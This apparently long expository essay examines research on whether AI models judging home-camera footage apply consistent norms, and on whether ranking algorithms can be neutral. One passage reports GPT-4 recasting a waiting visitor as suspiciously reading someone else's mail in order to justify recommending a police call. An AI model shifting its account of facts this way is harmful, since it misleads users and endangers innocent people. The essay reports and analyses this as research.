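The researchers used 928 videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas posted in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing footage. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators recorded what the person did, whether it was day or night, and the person's gender and skin tone. They labeled 39.4% of the videos as showing a crime, meaning a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the door, left immediately or talked to the resident.

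The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" The first question is factual and the second is normative. They asked each model each question three times per video.

The models rarely confirmed a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5% of its answers, and Claude did in about 12%. Yet GPT-4 recommended calling the police in about 20% of its answers, and Gemini and Claude in about 45%. For videos without a crime, GPT-4 still recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%.

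The response counts that Jain and colleagues published also give the rate for each activity:

| What the person did | GPT-4, when it answered | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited at the door | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Left the door at once | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Talked to the resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Stole something | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Broke into a vehicle, or tried to | 56% | 82% | 42% |
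| Broke into the home, or tried to | 78% | 57% | 59% |

GPT-4's order is sensible, although its last two figures rest on about 25 answers each. Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who left the door at once than for thieves. Claude recommended it more often for people waiting at the door than for people breaking into vehicles. It is hard to think of a norm that would justify either result. However, some of the errors may have been perceptual. A car is usually further from the camera than the doorstep, so a model may miss a hand on the car door and judge the person as a passer-by.

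The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer to the police question for 30.4% of videos, Gemini and Claude for 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 76.8%. These figures count "it depends" as a different answer from yes or no. Claude hedged this way 44% of the time and GPT-4 never did, so much of the disagreement is between a firm answer and a hedge. Two models can also disagree even if each is consistent. Jain and colleagues would rather have models with different norms than build a single norm into all of them, but they object that nobody can tell whose norms each model represents.

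### The effect of the neighbourhood

The researchers did not tell the models where a video came from, and the frames showed little beyond the front of a house. They used census data to check whether the models' answers varied with the neighbourhood anyway.

For Gemini, the simple comparison and the statistical analysis seem to contradict each other. In the simple comparison, when a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often for majority-white neighbourhoods (64.7% of answers) than for other neighbourhoods (51.8%). When the video showed no crime, the rates were almost equal.

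The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates how much each recorded factor changes the chance of a "yes" when the other factors stay the same. In this analysis, Gemini was less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with a higher share of white residents. For otherwise similar videos, the estimated chance was about 8 percentage points lower in a neighbourhood that was 80% white than in one that was 30% white. The difference was about 16 points for GPT-4, while Claude's was smaller and not statistically significant.

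Both of Gemini's results can be correct because they compare different things. The first compares simple rates for the crime videos, but those from white neighbourhoods may differ in other ways, such as the type of crime or the time of day. The regression adjusts for such differences and includes the crime-free videos. In the regression, for example, Gemini recommended calling the police more often where more people owned their homes. If the whiter neighbourhoods in the sample had more homeowners, this would have raised their simple rates and hidden an opposite association with race.

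The regression result for Gemini is fragile because it assumes that the neighbourhood has the same effect whether or not there is a crime, and the simple rates suggest that it does not. GPT-4's simple rates and regression point in the same direction, but its regression covers only 257 videos. A lower rate of calls is not always better, since a call about a burglar may help the resident, while a call about a harmless visitor may endanger the visitor.

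Gemini also used phrases such as "casing the property" more often for footage from minority neighbourhoods, and GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often for footage from white ones. The researchers did not record clothing, so they could not check whether more of the people filmed in white neighbourhoods were making deliveries. Skin tone had no detectable effect on GPT-4 or Claude. Gemini was slightly less likely to recommend calling the police on darker-skinned people, and hedged more often about them. Calacci told MIT News that a company would probably test for bias by skin tone and miss bias by neighbourhood.

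### Norms or arbitrary patterns

The recorded factors, including the activity, the time of day and the neighbourhood, explained 37% of the variation in GPT-4's answers, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. Jain concluded that models had not learned norms and values, though people assume they have. "Maybe all they are learning is arbitrary patterns or noise," he said in MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*.

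Noise is the less likely explanation. When the researchers repeated a question about the same video, GPT-4's answers differed in 0.8% of cases, Claude's in 5.4% and Gemini's in 9.9%. The researchers had chosen settings that reduce randomness, which accounts for some of this stability. Even so, if a model repeatedly gives different answers for two videos, something in the videos must be causing the difference. It may be clothing, a facial expression or an object in the person's hand, none of which the annotators recorded. Some of these would also matter to a sensible neighbour, so the unexplained variation is not all arbitrary.

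Some of the patterns also look like familiar norms. Darkness raised the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points in all three models, and many people would worry more about a stranger at the door at night. GPT-4 responded far more strongly to home break-ins than to visitors who waited. Other patterns, such as Gemini's tendency to treat people who leave quickly as suspicious, look like bad norms or no norm at all.

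A model can recommend calling the police without confirming a crime and still be consistent, since someone who sees a stranger testing door handles has good reason to call before being sure. The inconsistency is clearer when a model changes its account of the facts. GPT-4 described one person as standing near the door and reading some papers when asked about a crime, but as lingering suspiciously and looking through someone else's mail when asked about the police, and it then recommended a call. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. Across the study, though, the answers about crime are a poor guide to what the models had detected, because Jain suspects that their makers had restricted what they could say about it.

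The study also had no human baseline. Jain and colleagues doubted that residents would call the police about crime-free videos as often as Gemini and Claude recommended. They are probably right about videos of ordinary visitors, but every video came from an app that people use mainly to discuss crime and safety, so even the crime-free ones had probably worried somebody.

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time. The researchers excluded these refusals because a company could avoid them by rewording or repeating the question. Excluding them is fair in a study of risk, but it leaves out what may have been the clearest norm in the experiment, that a model should not pass judgement on strangers in pictures. GPT-4 applied this norm unevenly too, refusing only 28% of the questions about crime.

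The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Jain's. These models were unreliable judges of when to call the police, and nobody could have predicted their decisions from a stated norm. But they had learned some real patterns, including crude versions of some norms that people hold.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

Newer models have long since replaced all three. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses GPT-4's two accounts of the visitor as its example of norm inconsistency. Later studies have tested newer models, though mostly on written dilemmas.

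Rewording alone now changes few verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict under both wordings in at least nine scenarios. Madur also varied details such as a person's race, age or religion in ten other scenarios. Without extra reasoning, this changed at least one verdict in one scenario for Claude, two for GPT-5.5 and three for DeepSeek-V3.1. With reasoning, it did so in one scenario for each of the three models. Reasoning may therefore reduce this kind of inconsistency, though the numbers are small. Turning on reasoning also changed the ethical theory a model cited more often than it changed the verdict, which is another reason not to treat a model's justification as the source of its decision.

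Language models' moral verdicts depend more on how a story is told than on its exact words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to switch from blaming nobody to blaming him.

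The form of the question had a similar or larger effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and letting the model answer freely changed 55%. The narrator was judged at fault in 9.2% of free answers, compared with 38.2% when the models had to choose a verdict. Models built for longer reasoning were also sensitive to such changes. Two camera companies using the same model and footage may therefore get different judgements if one asks "Is this person a threat?" and the other asks "What is happening here?"

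Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told models to follow one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked three related questions about each scenario. They then translated the answers into logical statements to look for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. But they tested only small models that anyone can download, and their questions varied the moral tension slightly, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified.

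Other studies suggest that models do learn some norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predicted these norms more accurately than individual people did. In *SCENE* (2026), models joined group chats whose members followed unstated norms. The more examples Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before first breaking a norm, the less often they broke it later. Four openly available models showed no such effect. Models also sometimes kept to their own habits, following a norm of informal address almost every time but a norm of formal address much less often.

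A model that knows the usual norm may not know the local one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged behaviour such as laughing in different situations. A model that underestimates this variation might treat dropping in unannounced as equally odd everywhere. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that openly available models judged norm violations more wrong than people did, while most closed models came close to the human ratings. It also describes an "action bias" in the models' predictions of how people react to violations. A similar bias in a model judging home-camera footage would favour calling the police.

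Models may disagree partly because of gaps in the norms that companies write for them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Where models disagreed most, their answers violated the written specifications 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. The study traced the problem to principles that contradict one another or are too vague.

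A model can apply norms consistently and still judge badly. For example, a camera that recommended calling the police about everyone who came to the door after dark would be consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates consistency from validity by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered, and then whether it simply favors whoever tells the story. Training a model on its own moral arguments made it more decisive but also easier to sway.

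### Judging pictures instead of words

Camera footage adds difficulties that written dilemmas don't have. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented the same dilemmas as text and as computer-drawn scenes. With text, Llama 3.2's probability of choosing to act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the number of lives saved became more favourable. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the number. When models first described the picture and then judged the description, most behaved much as they did with text. This suggests that a model might apply norms more consistently to home-camera footage if it judged an accurate written description of the footage.

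In *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of what people ought to do in everyday videos, the best model scored 54% and people scored 92%, though newer models have since replaced those it tested. Models also often describe footage incorrectly. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested current systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events the best system reported, and the system attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong speaker. The recordings included many severe incidents, so footage of a quiet porch may be easier to describe. But if a model reports an event that never happened, it can recommend a needless call even when it applies a good norm correctly.

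### What home cameras now do

Language models in home cameras were mostly still to come when Jain and colleagues did their study. Ring introduced written descriptions of events in June 2025, according to TechRadar's *Your Ring doorbell and cameras are getting a huge upgrade*. Google's cameras write them too. Apple has added more descriptive alerts, according to Prospero's *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google* (2026). In November 2026, Google extended its descriptions to sounds such as barking and breaking glass, according to Sharma's *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (2026). Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* also lists screaming and gunshots.

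Even describing footage involves norms. TechRadar's *Ring anuncia tres nuevas funciones de inteligencia artificial* reports that Ring tuned its models to mention only what is relevant, which required someone to decide what counts as relevant. A reviewer for Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras have 30 days free AI commentary* found that the software wrote "a person" without giving a gender, and described her and her husband having sex as two people kissing. It also mistook a pushchair for a drinking tumbler. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relays an Australian user's complaint that Google's software had reported kangaroos and wallabies as people, a mistake that could alarm someone who receives the alert at night.

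Ring's Unusual Event Alerts, announced in January 2026, learn a household's routine and notify the owner of anything that does not fit it. According to T3's *Your Ring doorbell just got an AI upgrade*, they also explain why. This approach avoids imposing one standard on every home, but it treats what usually happens as if it were what should happen. It may flag a nurse on her first visit, who has done nothing wrong, and come to treat a neighbour who takes the owner's newspaper every morning as normal.

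Active Warnings, announced at the same time, come closest to the judgement that Jain and colleagues tested. According to EFTM (2026), the camera gives a spoken warning if the software classifies a person as a threat based on their location and actions. KnowTechie's *Ring's AI upgrades help cameras ignore the neighbor's cat* adds that a human expert reviews the situation remotely. The reviewer may prevent a needless call to the police, but a harmless visitor may already have heard the warning.

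Google lets owners supply the norm themselves. Since May 2026, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, they have been able to describe an event in ordinary words and set an automation to run when a camera detects it. An owner might ask for every light to come on when somebody loiters at the door. The model still has to judge whether the person on the step is loitering or waiting for someone to answer the bell.

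## Whether a ranking system can be neutral

A company whose feed spreads quarrels, or whose camera mistakes a visitor for a burglar, can reply that software is only a tool and that people decide how to use it. Some companies go further and call their products neutral. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results "in a neutral way". If ranking can be neutral in every sense, it contains no norms to look for.

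Suppose a video site ranks videos by how many minutes it predicts a viewer will watch. Its designers want only to please viewers, and assume that people spend the most time watching what they like best. For one viewer, the site predicts three minutes for a guide to mending a puncture and four for a film claiming that the moon landings were faked. The site therefore ranks the film first, although nobody at the company has any view about the moon landings.

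### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis holds that artefacts are only means to people's ends, so only their use is good or bad. Its best-known expression is the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that technology makes no moral difference, is easy to refute. In an example he takes from the philosophers Peterson and Spahn, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. This kills ten million people if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb and nobody if it is empty, so the bomb's presence changes how one should judge the act.

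According to the weak version, artefacts change what an action brings about, and therefore how bad it is, but the values still belong to people. Accepting that artefacts have this effect makes the weak version much harder to refute. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a position of this kind. He argues that people have values and act on them, whereas taking an artefact apart would reveal only its materials and parts. On this view, the video site's wish to please came from its designers, the claims about the moon came from the film-maker, and the viewer chose to watch. The formula only sorted numbers, and a school could use the same formula to find out which lessons hold its pupils' attention.

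One reply is that tools also change what people value, but a defender of the thesis can accept this too. In an example that Tollon borrows, the microwave oven made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, and people came to value eating alone more. But a drought also changes what people value, and no one thinks that a drought contains values. A better reply has to look at how a ranking is made.

### Neutrality as keeping to an aim

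The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, begins with neutrality in science. Philosophers usually hold that science is neutral only if non-epistemic values, such as money and politics, play no role in its core practices. Epistemic values, such as consistency and fit with the evidence, are those that lead towards the truth. Core practices include gathering evidence but not applying for grants. A scientist who discards evidence that a virus escaped from a laboratory, because publishing it might start a war, is not being neutral, even if her motive is good.

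Phillips-Brown suggests that her motive compromises neutrality because science aims at truth, and keeping the peace lies outside that aim. He applies the same reasoning to machines. Many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. A copier's aim is to make copies, and this restriction serves an outside value, the integrity of the currency. The copier is therefore not neutral, though few people would want it to be.

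He uses "aim" to mean what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, which may differ from what its owner wants from it. A copier that will not copy banknotes is still a copier, and a search engine run for profit is still a search engine. On the standard view, the aim of a search engine is relevance, so it is neutral only if no other value affects how it ranks pages. The operator's profits, world peace and the protection of children are all external values, whether or not they are good.

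Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can meet this standard, because relevance has several dimensions, including what a page is about, how well known its subject is, how similar that subject is to the query, and how much the page tells the reader. For example, a child searching for "hurricane" might find two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form and mentions Hortense, an unremarkable storm. The other is brief but covers Hurricane Katrina. Suppose the first page scores 0.9 for information and 0.2 for fame, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8. If both dimensions count equally, the second page wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If information counts for 60% and fame for 40%, the first wins by 0.62 to 0.56. The ranking depends on the weights, which must come from something other than the idea of relevance.

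A searcher's purpose often determines how much weight each ranking criterion should get. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that this was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, while Sutton explained why he chose banks, so the two men would have needed different pages for the same query. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to determine these weights.

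Phillips-Brown argues that choosing at random would not help either. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If every candidate has the same chance, a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If each party has the same chance, each Democrat has a one in four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both.

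This last argument is better evidence that every ranking benefits someone than that a value lies behind every ranking, which is what Phillips-Brown needs to show. His definition concerns the values that play a role in a ranking, whereas the lottery example concerns who gains from it. If an editor puts six names in a hat because that is how people usually draw lots, Republicans get better odds, but the editor has not acted on any view about parties. Phillips-Brown could answer that treating candidates equally is itself a value, but an engineer who leaves a setting at its default may not be acting even on that.

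His account is more useful for deciding which complaints make sense. External values can override relevance, by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, or supplement it, by deciding between pages that relevance cannot separate. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for overriding relevance in favour of its own shopping service. One of the complainants was Foundem, a British price-comparison site that had fallen from Google's top three results to the 70s in June 2006. An engine that refuses to show images of child abuse also overrides relevance, and rightly. An engine only supplements relevance with the value of preserving life when it ranks a page that dissuades people from suicide above an equally eligible page that describes methods. Since an engine can avoid overriding relevance but can't avoid supplementing it, people can reasonably complain about which outside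 values enter a ranking, but not that any do.

A company might instead make a narrower claim, such as that political values play no role in its rankings. Phillips-Brown thinks this is possible but may not satisfy people whom the ranking disadvantages. If an engine weights fame heavily, a small party will rank low, and the party can fairly object that other weights would have served searchers just as well. Critics of X could object in the same way to the political shift that the 2023 experiment found among its users.

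The argument also applies to measures other than relevance. A program that sorts children in foster care into low, medium and high risk needs a threshold for "high", and the aim of sorting them does not determine whether that threshold should be 10% or 50%. A camera that classifies visitors as threats also needs a threshold.

Whether the video site is neutral depends on how one describes its aim. If the aim is viewing time, the site is perfectly neutral, because minutes are measured on a single scale and no other value affects the ranking. If the aim is to show people what interests them, as a Facebook manager said of its feed in 2016, the site is not neutral. A video can absorb people now, be useful to them tomorrow, or be something they are glad to have seen, and ranking by minutes counts only the first. Phillips-Brown acknowledges in a footnote that an aim may itself favour some groups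 or ways of life, but his account takes the aim as given, which leaves out the most important choice about a feed.

### Values inside the calculation

People who agree on an aim still have to predict which items will serve it. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values enter at this stage too. She claims that even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. Her argument therefore does not depend on prejudiced data or greedy companies.

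Her first argument is that data alone never determine which conclusion to draw. Suppose the video site's records show that a man watched a similar film last week. He may have believed it, laughed at it or fallen asleep during it. He might want another film like it, or he might never want to see one again, and the records are consistent with either. To predict anything, a program needs assumptions that are not in the data, such as that people will keep behaving as they have, or that a simple pattern is more likely than a complicated one.

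A defender of value-free algorithms can accept this and still insist that such assumptions need only serve the truth, but Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, doubts that they can be separated from social values. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism, and about twenty years later researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had. Simplicity, which looks like a purely scientific virtue, meant in this case treating men as the standard patient.

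Her second argument, about errors, draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner's point in 1953 that how sure one needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should test a seat-belt buckle more strictly than a trouser-belt buckle. In Johnson's version, the pictures given to software that detects people don't determine how many mistakes are too many. Software that is right 75% of the time could be good enough to switch on office lights, but a self-driving car would need it to be nearly perfect.

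In machine learning, this judgement is expressed as a loss function, which specifies how heavily each error counts against the model in training. The choice of loss function can affect which video the site ranks first. Suppose ten earlier viewers with similar histories tried both videos. All ten watched three minutes of the puncture guide. Nine stopped watching the moon film after one minute, and the tenth watched for 31 minutes.

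If the loss is the square of the error, the model does best by predicting the average, which for the film is (9 × 1 + 31) ÷ 10 = 4 minutes, and the film ranks first. If the loss is the size of the error, the model does best by predicting the median, which is one minute, and the puncture guide ranks first. The data and the aim are the same in both cases, so whoever picked the loss function decided whether fascinating one viewer in ten should outweigh mildly helping all ten. It is therefore harder to separate predicting people's reactions from deciding what those reactions are worth than X's weighted sum suggests.

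Some philosophers reply that a scientist, or a program, should only report probabilities and leave others to act on them. The makers of COMPAS, which scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend, could say that judges make the decisions. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who reports a probability accepts that the figure is right, which can also be a mistake. His critics answer that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting anything. Johnson leaves that dispute open because most programs also classify things and act on the result. A feed, for example, has to put something at the top.

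Her conclusion needs a qualification, because an engineer may have taken the squared loss from a standard software library without considering anybody's interests. The choice has effects that people care about, but that doesn't mean anyone judged the fascinated viewer to matter more than the other nine. Johnson would say that an algorithm takes on values from its surroundings whatever its engineers were thinking, as the dose of Ambien did. That is a good reason to inspect such choices, but it stretches the word "value" to cover any effect that somebody might object to.

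### What a design invites people to do

Tollon looks for values in what an artefact leads people to do. He uses the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, an action that something makes possible. A desk affords writing to a person and shelter to an animal. Building on work by the philosopher Michael Klenk, Tollon adds that affordances vary in force. A handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but the rifle's affordance is stronger. Affordances also vary with the person, so a glass of water is more inviting to a thirsty person. Jenny Davis's *How Artifacts Afford* distinguishes more finely between designs that request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow actions. In these terms, the photocopier refuses to copy banknotes, and the video site encourages people to watch whatever it has put at the top.

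On this view YouTube is not neutral. Tollon argues that its engineers designed its recommendations in a way that attracts viewers' attention and has steered people towards conspiracy videos. The design also makes some actions difficult. When Rieder and colleagues examined the site, viewers could not set their subscriptions as the opening page, and they could correct the recommendations only by marking individual videos "not interested".

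The evidence about conspiracy videos has become more mixed since then. Tollon relied on an audit that found that YouTube promoted them. A later study, described by the blog The NESS (2026), found that recommendations became narrower over time but not more extreme, and concluded that users were largely responsible for their own echo chambers. Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, objects that critics settled too early on the recommendation algorithm, which is only one of the site's features.

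A site that ranks by viewing time encourages people to keep watching, but this is different from treating watching as something people ought to do. A low garden wall makes it easy for passers-by to sit down, though its owner may hate it when they do. The concept of affordance explains how a design can lead to conduct that nobody intended, so it cannot by itself identify a norm.

### Intended values and side effects

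As Tollon quotes them, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value only if its designers intentionally designed it for that value and its designed properties can achieve the value, or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances. Van de Poel's later definition, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, requires that a value be intended and also "realized if the artifact or system is properly used".

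Their example is a sea dyke, which embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it can do so. If nobody maintained it and it burst, it would still embody safety, although it would no longer keep anyone safe. A kitchen knife's only function is to cut, so it does not embody health, even if a cook uses it to prepare healthy meals.

On the video site, pleasing viewers meets the first condition because the designers intended it. It also meets the second, and the site embodies the value of pleasing viewers, if the films people watch longest are mostly ones they like. If people often sit through films they later regret, as YouTube found its viewers did, the designers intended the value but failed to build it in. The prominence of the moon film fails the first condition because nobody designed the site to promote it. It is a side effect, even if it happens regularly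 or does harm.

One of several objections that Tollon relays from Klenk is that intentions can be hard to establish, and that identical artefacts can be made with different intentions. Another company could copy the video site's code because it had noticed that long videos make people angry, and it wanted to anger them. The two sites would then embody different values while showing everyone the same videos. Tollon adds that if intentions alone determine an artefact's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads, as the neutrality thesis maintains. The second condition partly answers this, because a designer's good intentions do not give an artefact a value unless the artefact can fulfil them.

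Klenk also objects that an artefact's value could never change, because nobody can alter why its designers made it. This objection matters less for feeds than for dykes, because engineers often retrain models and adjust weights, and each release is a new design decision. Van de Poel himself allows that an adaptive system can lose a value it once embodied. For instance, a site that once pleased its viewers might begin to bore them if film-makers learned to pad their videos.

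More seriously, the two conditions leave out standards that nobody intended a system to learn but that can still govern what it does, such as the home-camera models' tendency to recommend calling the police after dark.

### Why "not neutral" does not mean "encodes a norm"

A ranking can favour someone even when no norm supports favouring them. An alphabetical list of plumbers brings more work to Aardvark Plumbing than to Young & Sons, but nobody thinks that plumbers whose names begin with A should get more work. The video site favours the moon film in much the same way.

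A ranking can also be neutral and still encode a norm. If the site's aim is viewing time, the ranking satisfies Phillips-Brown's definition of neutrality, yet it applies the standard that videos which hold people longer ought to come first. That norm is in the site's aim, which his definition does not assess.

One way to tell a norm from a side effect is to ask what the people responsible would treat as a mistake. If the site placed a video with a predicted viewing time of three minutes above one with four, its engineers would look for a bug, so ranking by predicted viewing time is a norm on this site. If viewers lost interest in the moon and the film sank down the page, the engineers would have nothing to fix, so the film's success is only a side effect.

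### What evidence would show that a norm is present

Outsiders can rarely watch engineers decide what counts as a bug. Rieder and colleagues recommend "encircling", a technique they adapt from research on security agencies. Investigators study a secretive system from several angles instead of waiting for access. Rieder and colleagues apply the technique to YouTube in three layers, which they call ambient technical knowledge, local design conditions and materialised values.

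Ambient technical knowledge is what engineers have learned before they join a company. A standard handbook lists fourteen properties that a recommender system might be designed for, including accuracy, novelty, diversity, privacy and trust, which makes it harder to regard viewing time as the only natural choice. The field's habits can also explain a standard that nobody at a company deliberately chose. GroupLens, an influential 1994 system, compared users' behaviour and ignored the items' content. An engineer who had learned that approach might build a video site whose formula ignores whether a film is true.

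Local design conditions include a company's publications and its sources of income. YouTube's engineers described their recommender system in papers of 2010, 2016 and 2019. In the first, they wanted viewers to understand why a video had been recommended, an aim the later papers left out. In the second, they preferred viewing time to clicks, to guard against misleading titles. In the third, they distinguished engagement, such as clicking, from satisfaction, such as liking a video. A stated reason for choosing a measure is good evidence of a norm, such as the norm that titles should not trick people. An omission is weaker evidence, since another team may have dealt with the subject. Income matters because a company may publish only its more attractive reasons. YouTube earned $15 billion from advertising in 2019, which gave it a strong reason to want longer viewing, whatever its engineers wrote.

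Materialised values are those visible in a finished system's interface and results. Evidence of these values is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If an audit finds radical videos among the recommendations, the company may favour their politics, or it may have left the ranking alone while divisive videos held people's attention. Rieder and colleagues concede that the question of whose values are at work is "exceedingly difficult to answer".

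An investigator could narrow the possibilities by comparing pairs of videos on the imaginary site that have the same predicted viewing time, where only one video in each pair alleges a hoax. If the system still ranked the videos alleging a hoax higher, something other than viewing time would be favouring them, and it would be worth searching the code, the instructions and the training data for the cause. If it ranked them no higher than the others, the norm about viewing time would be enough to explain their success.

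Rieder and colleagues also suspect that YouTube's engineers know roughly how their system behaves, and infer that its results are to some extent intentional. This doesn't follow, because people can foresee an effect without wanting it. But a company that knows about a harmful side effect and leaves it in place has decided that its objective matters more than the harm, and that priority is a norm. YouTube eventually changed its priority. In 2019 it described limits on recommending "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that the earth is flat, and reported that Americans' viewing of such videos through recommendations had fallen by more than half. From then on, putting a flat-earth video at the top of the page counted as an error, even if the viewer would have watched all of it.

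## Ranking feeds by values stated in words

YouTube added its limit on flat-earth videos to a ranking it had designed for other purposes. Some researchers have instead started by naming the values a feed should promote, then ranked posts by those values. Because the values are stated, outsiders can check the results against them without having to guess what the ranking was meant to promote.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank social media feeds using 19 basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory researchers have tested in many countries. They include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with similar values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Caring, for example, is close to equality and opposite achievement and power.

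To turn these values into an order of posts, the method needs numbers for both the posts and the user.

### From a value to a place in the feed

A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post, including its pictures and the descriptions of any links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The user has a slider for each value, running from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more). A slider left at 0 has no effect. The software multiplies each of the post's scores by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

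score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v₁ is how strongly the post expresses the first value, and w₁ is the user's weight for it. X's scoring formula has the same form, but it adds up predicted reactions, and the company sets the weights.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine two users, Jeanne and Jeff. Jeanne gives Caring, Responsibility and Equality a weight of 1, and Achievement, Power and Wealth a weight of −1, while Jeff does the reverse. The table applies their weights to four real posts whose labels the researchers published. The researchers labelled the first post by hand, as an example for the model, and GPT-4o labelled the others.

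| Post | Labels on the six values | Jeanne's score | Jeff's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House announces research on women's health | Caring 4, Responsibility 5, Equality 5 | 14 | −14 |
| A rumour about a Democratic politician's prospects | None | 0 | 0 |
| A tour of Tesla's new computing cluster | Achievement 5 | −5 | 5 |
| A man explains how he became a vice-president at Amazon | Achievement 6, Power 3 | −9 | 9 |

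Jeanne sees the posts in the order shown, and Jeff sees them in reverse. Suppose Jeanne then decides she wants to hear about her colleagues' successes, and moves Achievement from −1 to 0.5. The Tesla post rises to 2.5 and overtakes the rumour. The Amazon post rises to 0, because its 3 points for achievement cancel its 3 points for power. It ties with the rumour, and the software breaks ties by keeping X's original order.

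Most posts score 0 on any given value, so ties are common. If a user moves only one slider, all the posts that don't express that value stay in X's order relative to one another.

GPT-4o gives a score of 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that contradict it, so a recipe and a cruel joke both get 0 for Caring. Jeanne can use the Caring slider to bring kind posts to the top, but she can't use it to push the joke below the recipe unless posts that contradict a value get negative scores.

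Jeanne's weights are an explicit norm for her feed. If the rumour appeared above the post about women's health, she could point to her sliders and call the ranking a mistake. A reader of X's ordinary feed can only say that he doesn't like what he sees.

### Whether the labels are right

The method depends on the labels, and some labels in the table are debatable. GPT-4o gave both the Amazon post and the Tesla post 0 for Wealth, although the first is partly about getting a raise and the second is about a cluster of 100,000 expensive chips.

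Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels more systematically on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had already rated. On average, each person's rating differed from the mean of the other people's ratings by 1.07 points on the seven-point scale. GPT-4o's labels differed from the human average by 0.95 points, so the model was slightly closer to the average than a typical person was.

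That is fair for a model replacing one human rater, but an error of nearly a point is large when most labels are 0. Errors can also accumulate when a user moves several sliders. They are unlikely to reverse the top and bottom of Jeanne's feed, which are 23 points apart under her first settings, but they could easily swap posts that are two or three points apart. GPT-4o was least accurate on humility (1.41) and caring (1.31). People also disagreed most about caring, with a mean difference of 1.62.

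Newer models might reduce the error, but people will still disagree. If half the readers of a post see loyalty in it and half see obedience, the average label describes neither group's view. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest building separate classifiers for groups of users who perceive values differently. They also warn that language models tend to reflect Western values, and that it is hard to tell whether this has distorted the scores because there is no objectively correct label.

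### Whether people recognise their own values

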